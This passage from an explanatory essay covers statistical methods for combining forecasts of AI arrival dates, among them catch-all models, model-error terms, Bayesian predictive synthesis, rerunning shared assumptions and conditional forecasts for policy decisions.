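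A catch-all that makes no predictions can't gain or lose weight as evidence arrives, so the forecaster can give it vague predictions about the near future. The AI Futures Project's fastest model distribution put less than 4% on the speed-up in AI progress that probably occurred by November 2026. Suppose a forecaster had put 70% on such models and 30% on a catch-all that gave the speed-up a 20% chance. If the speed-up is real and we treat the models' figure as exactly 4%, Bayes' rule moves the weights to 32% on the models and 68% on the catch-all. The forecaster would have to write the 20% down in advance, because it is easy to invent a catch-all afterwards that would have predicted whatever happened.

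### Model error, and which way it points

A catch-all treats an assumption as either true or false, but many models are wrong by degrees. In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for this when fitting computer simulations to measurements. In simplified form, it is

measurement = simulation output + model error + measurement error

The model error is the gap that would remain between the simulation and reality even with the best possible settings. The analyst gives it its own probability distribution. For an arrival date, a forecaster could add a model error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. If the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 4 years and is independent of the model error, the total standard deviation is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 years.

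When the error is shared, the forecaster should add it once, to the combined forecast, so that averaging the models doesn't shrink it.

Engineers can estimate the model error by comparing the model with measurements of the real system, though even they may struggle to tell whether a miss came from a badly chosen setting or from something the simulation leaves out. AI forecasters have no arrival dates to compare with their models, and the error they measure on one-year benchmark forecasts may be a poor guide to the error over ten years. The 5 years is therefore another judgment.

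Forecasters often make this correction informally. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2030 according to the AI Futures Project's model. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for training data shortages that the model didn't include. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo used the same model and kept its median, but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050.

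It isn't obvious why unknown flaws in a model should be a reason to move its forecast later. Lifland did so because of his experience with the group's previous model. It had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he had chosen 2030 instead, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller correction to the new model's forecast because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. This is only one case, though, and no superhuman coder had yet been built to show which date was closer. By contrast, the flaw in Cotra's and Davidson's models pushed their forecasts later, since algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed.

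A more general argument is that modellers tend to forget obstacles. Someone who lists the abilities an AI system still needs will probably miss a few, and each one adds time. But modellers can forget shortcuts too, and Lifland allows for this in the period after the automated coder arrives. He thinks unknown flaws point towards slower progress in that period as well, but he judged other omissions more important, including AI's help with designing and producing hardware. He therefore raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of that arrival from 43% to 60%.

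Greater uncertainty also moves the late end of a forecast range more than the early end, because an event that hasn't happened can't arrive in the past. Suppose the median is five years away and the true wait could be half or double that, giving a range of 2.5 to 10 years. If the forecaster becomes less sure and allows for a factor of three, the range becomes 1.7 to 15 years. The early end moves by less than a year and the late end by five, while the median stays the same.

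So unknown flaws justify a wider forecast, with most of the extra width on the later side. To move the median, a forecaster needs a reason to expect errors in one direction. A shortage of training data is such a reason, and it may justify part of Lifland's shift of about a year and a half. For flaws that are truly unknown, Kokotajlo's correction is easier to defend. (Even he didn't keep the median purely on principle. Caution pushed him towards later dates, and some private information pushed him towards earlier ones.)

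### Bayesian predictive synthesis

A more ambitious approach is to model how the forecasts relate to the outcome and to one another. McAlinn and West developed a method for this in 2019 called Bayesian predictive synthesis. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, give the formula, which for a single outcome y and J models is

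p(y | Φ) = ∫ α(y | f₁, …, f_J, Φ) × h₁(f₁) × … × h_J(f_J) df₁ … df_J

- hⱼ is model j's forecast distribution, and fⱼ is one value drawn from it.
- α, the synthesis function, is what the forecaster would believe about y if the models had given exactly the values f₁ to f_J.
- Φ stands for the synthesis function's parameters, including the weights.

To calculate this, a computer draws a date from each model's forecast, puts the dates into the synthesis function, draws an outcome, and repeats the process many times. A common choice of synthesis function is

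y = θ₀ + θ₁f₁ + … + θ_J f_J + noise

The weights θ₁ to θ_J can be negative and needn't sum to one. The constant θ₀ corrects an error that all the forecasts share, which no set of weights in a linear pool can do.

Suppose two models forecast 2030 and 2034, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. With weights of one half, no constant and no noise, the result is 2032 with a standard deviation of 2.1 years. If the forecaster believes both models are about two years too early, and could share a further error with a standard deviation of 4 years, the result becomes 2034 with a standard deviation of 4.5. (With a constant of zero, this is just the model-error term from the previous method.)

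Kobayashi and colleagues estimated these parameters from past forecasts when they combined four models of US inflation. They started with equal weights and a very loose prior on the constant, fitted both to 61 quarters of resolved forecasts from early 1998 to early 2013, and kept updating them until 2019. Two of the models ended up with mostly positive weights, and the other two with weights that were negative or close to zero. By the end of the test, the combination was about as accurate as the best single model or better, depending on the measure.

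With no resolved arrival dates, the forecaster's prior for θ₀ never changes. A prior as loose as the one for inflation would make an AGI forecast uselessly wide, and a tight one would largely fix the size of the shared error in advance. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the design of the synthesis function and the priors to the analyst, which is reasonable when decades of data can correct a poor choice. For AI timelines, the method is mainly useful because it makes the forecaster write down a belief about the shared error, so that others can dispute it.

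### Replacing a shared input

It is often easier to test a shared assumption than to guess how wrong it might be. The forecaster

1. lists the inputs that several models use
2. replaces one of them with a plausible alternative, or removes it
3. reruns every model with its other settings unchanged
4. reports how far each forecast and the combined forecast move.

Changing an assumption and rerunning each model shows which models share it and how strongly each depends on it. For example, replacing the accelerating trend in METR's time horizon with a constant doubling time moves the forecast of the AI Futures Project's old time-horizon model from January 2027 to September 2028, 20 months later. The same change moves the newer model's forecast five years later with Kokotajlo's settings. The comparison is rough because the milestones and settings differ slightly. A base-rate model's forecast wouldn't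 change, so the average of the three models' dates would move about 27 months later.

A forecaster can also use a rerun to get a number for the catch-all. If the models give 60% by 2030 with the accelerating trend and 35% with the constant one, and the forecaster gives the constant trend a 30% chance, the combined forecast is 52.5%. This is still incomplete because it covers only the one alternative that the forecaster thought of.

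The inputs may also depend on one another. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other settings fixed when he changed the trend, because a constant doubling time also changes how he interprets long time horizons, and therefore how long a horizon an automated coder needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties from a workshop of 22 experts, mostly about models of catastrophic misuse of AI. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. The number of possible pairs grows from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Modelling the links directly can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats the purpose. Forecasters can at least change two inputs together when they have clear reason to think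 the inputs are connected.

The workshop's most practical suggestion is to keep a record of each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Updates would then follow new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than a fixed schedule. If several timeline models used the same record, a forecaster could see which of them to rerun when there was a new estimate of METR's doubling time. Kokotajlo published something similar for his own forecast in December 2025. He wrote that if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, that would point to earlier dates, and that growth of twofold or less would point to later ones.

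A forecaster could also use lists of inputs to give similar models less weight, as climate scientists do using their models' output. Suppose there are ten inputs, models A and B differ on two of them, and model C differs from both on all ten. The distance is then 0.2 between A and B, and 1 between C and either of them. George's rule gives A and B weights of 0.27 each and C a weight of 0.45.

Unlike a discount based on outputs, this one doesn't penalise B and C if they reach the same date from different inputs. It can also detect similarity between models with different outputs, such as the two methods behind AI 2027, whose dates were 16 months apart.

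Someone has to decide how much each input counts. The reruns can help, because an input that moves the date by five years should matter more than one that moves it by a month. But Luo and colleagues warn that weights based only on diversity can favour a persistently bad model just because it differs from better ones. An input that all the models share still needs a rerun or a catch-all, because the discount can't correct for it.

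### Separate forecasts for separate assumptions

A forecaster can also report separate forecasts for when the assumption holds and when it fails, instead of averaging them. In the catch-all example, the forecaster would report a 60% chance of an automated coder by 2030 if the trend holds and a 15% chance if it doesn't. A reader who thinks the trend will hold with probability p can then calculate the combined forecast as 15% + 45% × p. Someone who is 50% confident that it will hold gets 37.5%, and someone who is 90% confident gets 55.5%. Neither could work out these numbers from a single published figure of 46.5%.

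This becomes unwieldy with many assumptions. Five yes-or-no assumptions have 32 combinations, and few people will read 32 forecasts. The reruns can show which one or two assumptions matter most, and the forecaster can average over the others.

Sarma and colleagues go further and suggest that decision-makers should try to understand the different views of technological change behind the forecasts, instead of averaging the forecasts as if they were independent. In one view, more computing power and AI-assisted research will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. In another, AGI needs new ideas and may take until the 2050s or longer. People with a third view mainly doubt that capable AI will transform the economy quickly, so they could agree with either of the other views about when AGI will arrive.

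Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend setting clear triggers for changing the plan. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind later dates. With this approach, planners don't need a precise weight for any model, and they can still prepare for an unlikely but important case that an average would hide.

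Planning with scenarios still involves probabilities. Planners can't prepare equally for everything, and when they call a scenario plausible enough to deserve money, they are already roughly judging its probability. Jackson and colleagues argue that scenarios without numbers aren't enough to set risk thresholds or compare policies. They favour averaging the results of several models, but they list how to combine the models' outputs as an open research problem. They also say that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions agree, but this is true only to the extent that the models differ in the assumptions that matter.

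*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that people have to work with rough probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. According to the essay, probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and people have to extract them from experts' qualitative assessments.

A rough probability for the shared assumption may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $4 billion if an automated coder arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of arrival is above 25%. With forecasts of 60% if the trend continues and 15% if it doesn't, the trend needs only about a 22% chance of continuing to reach that threshold. Officials who disagree about whether the trend's chance is 50% or 90% can therefore fund the preparations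 without resolving their disagreement.
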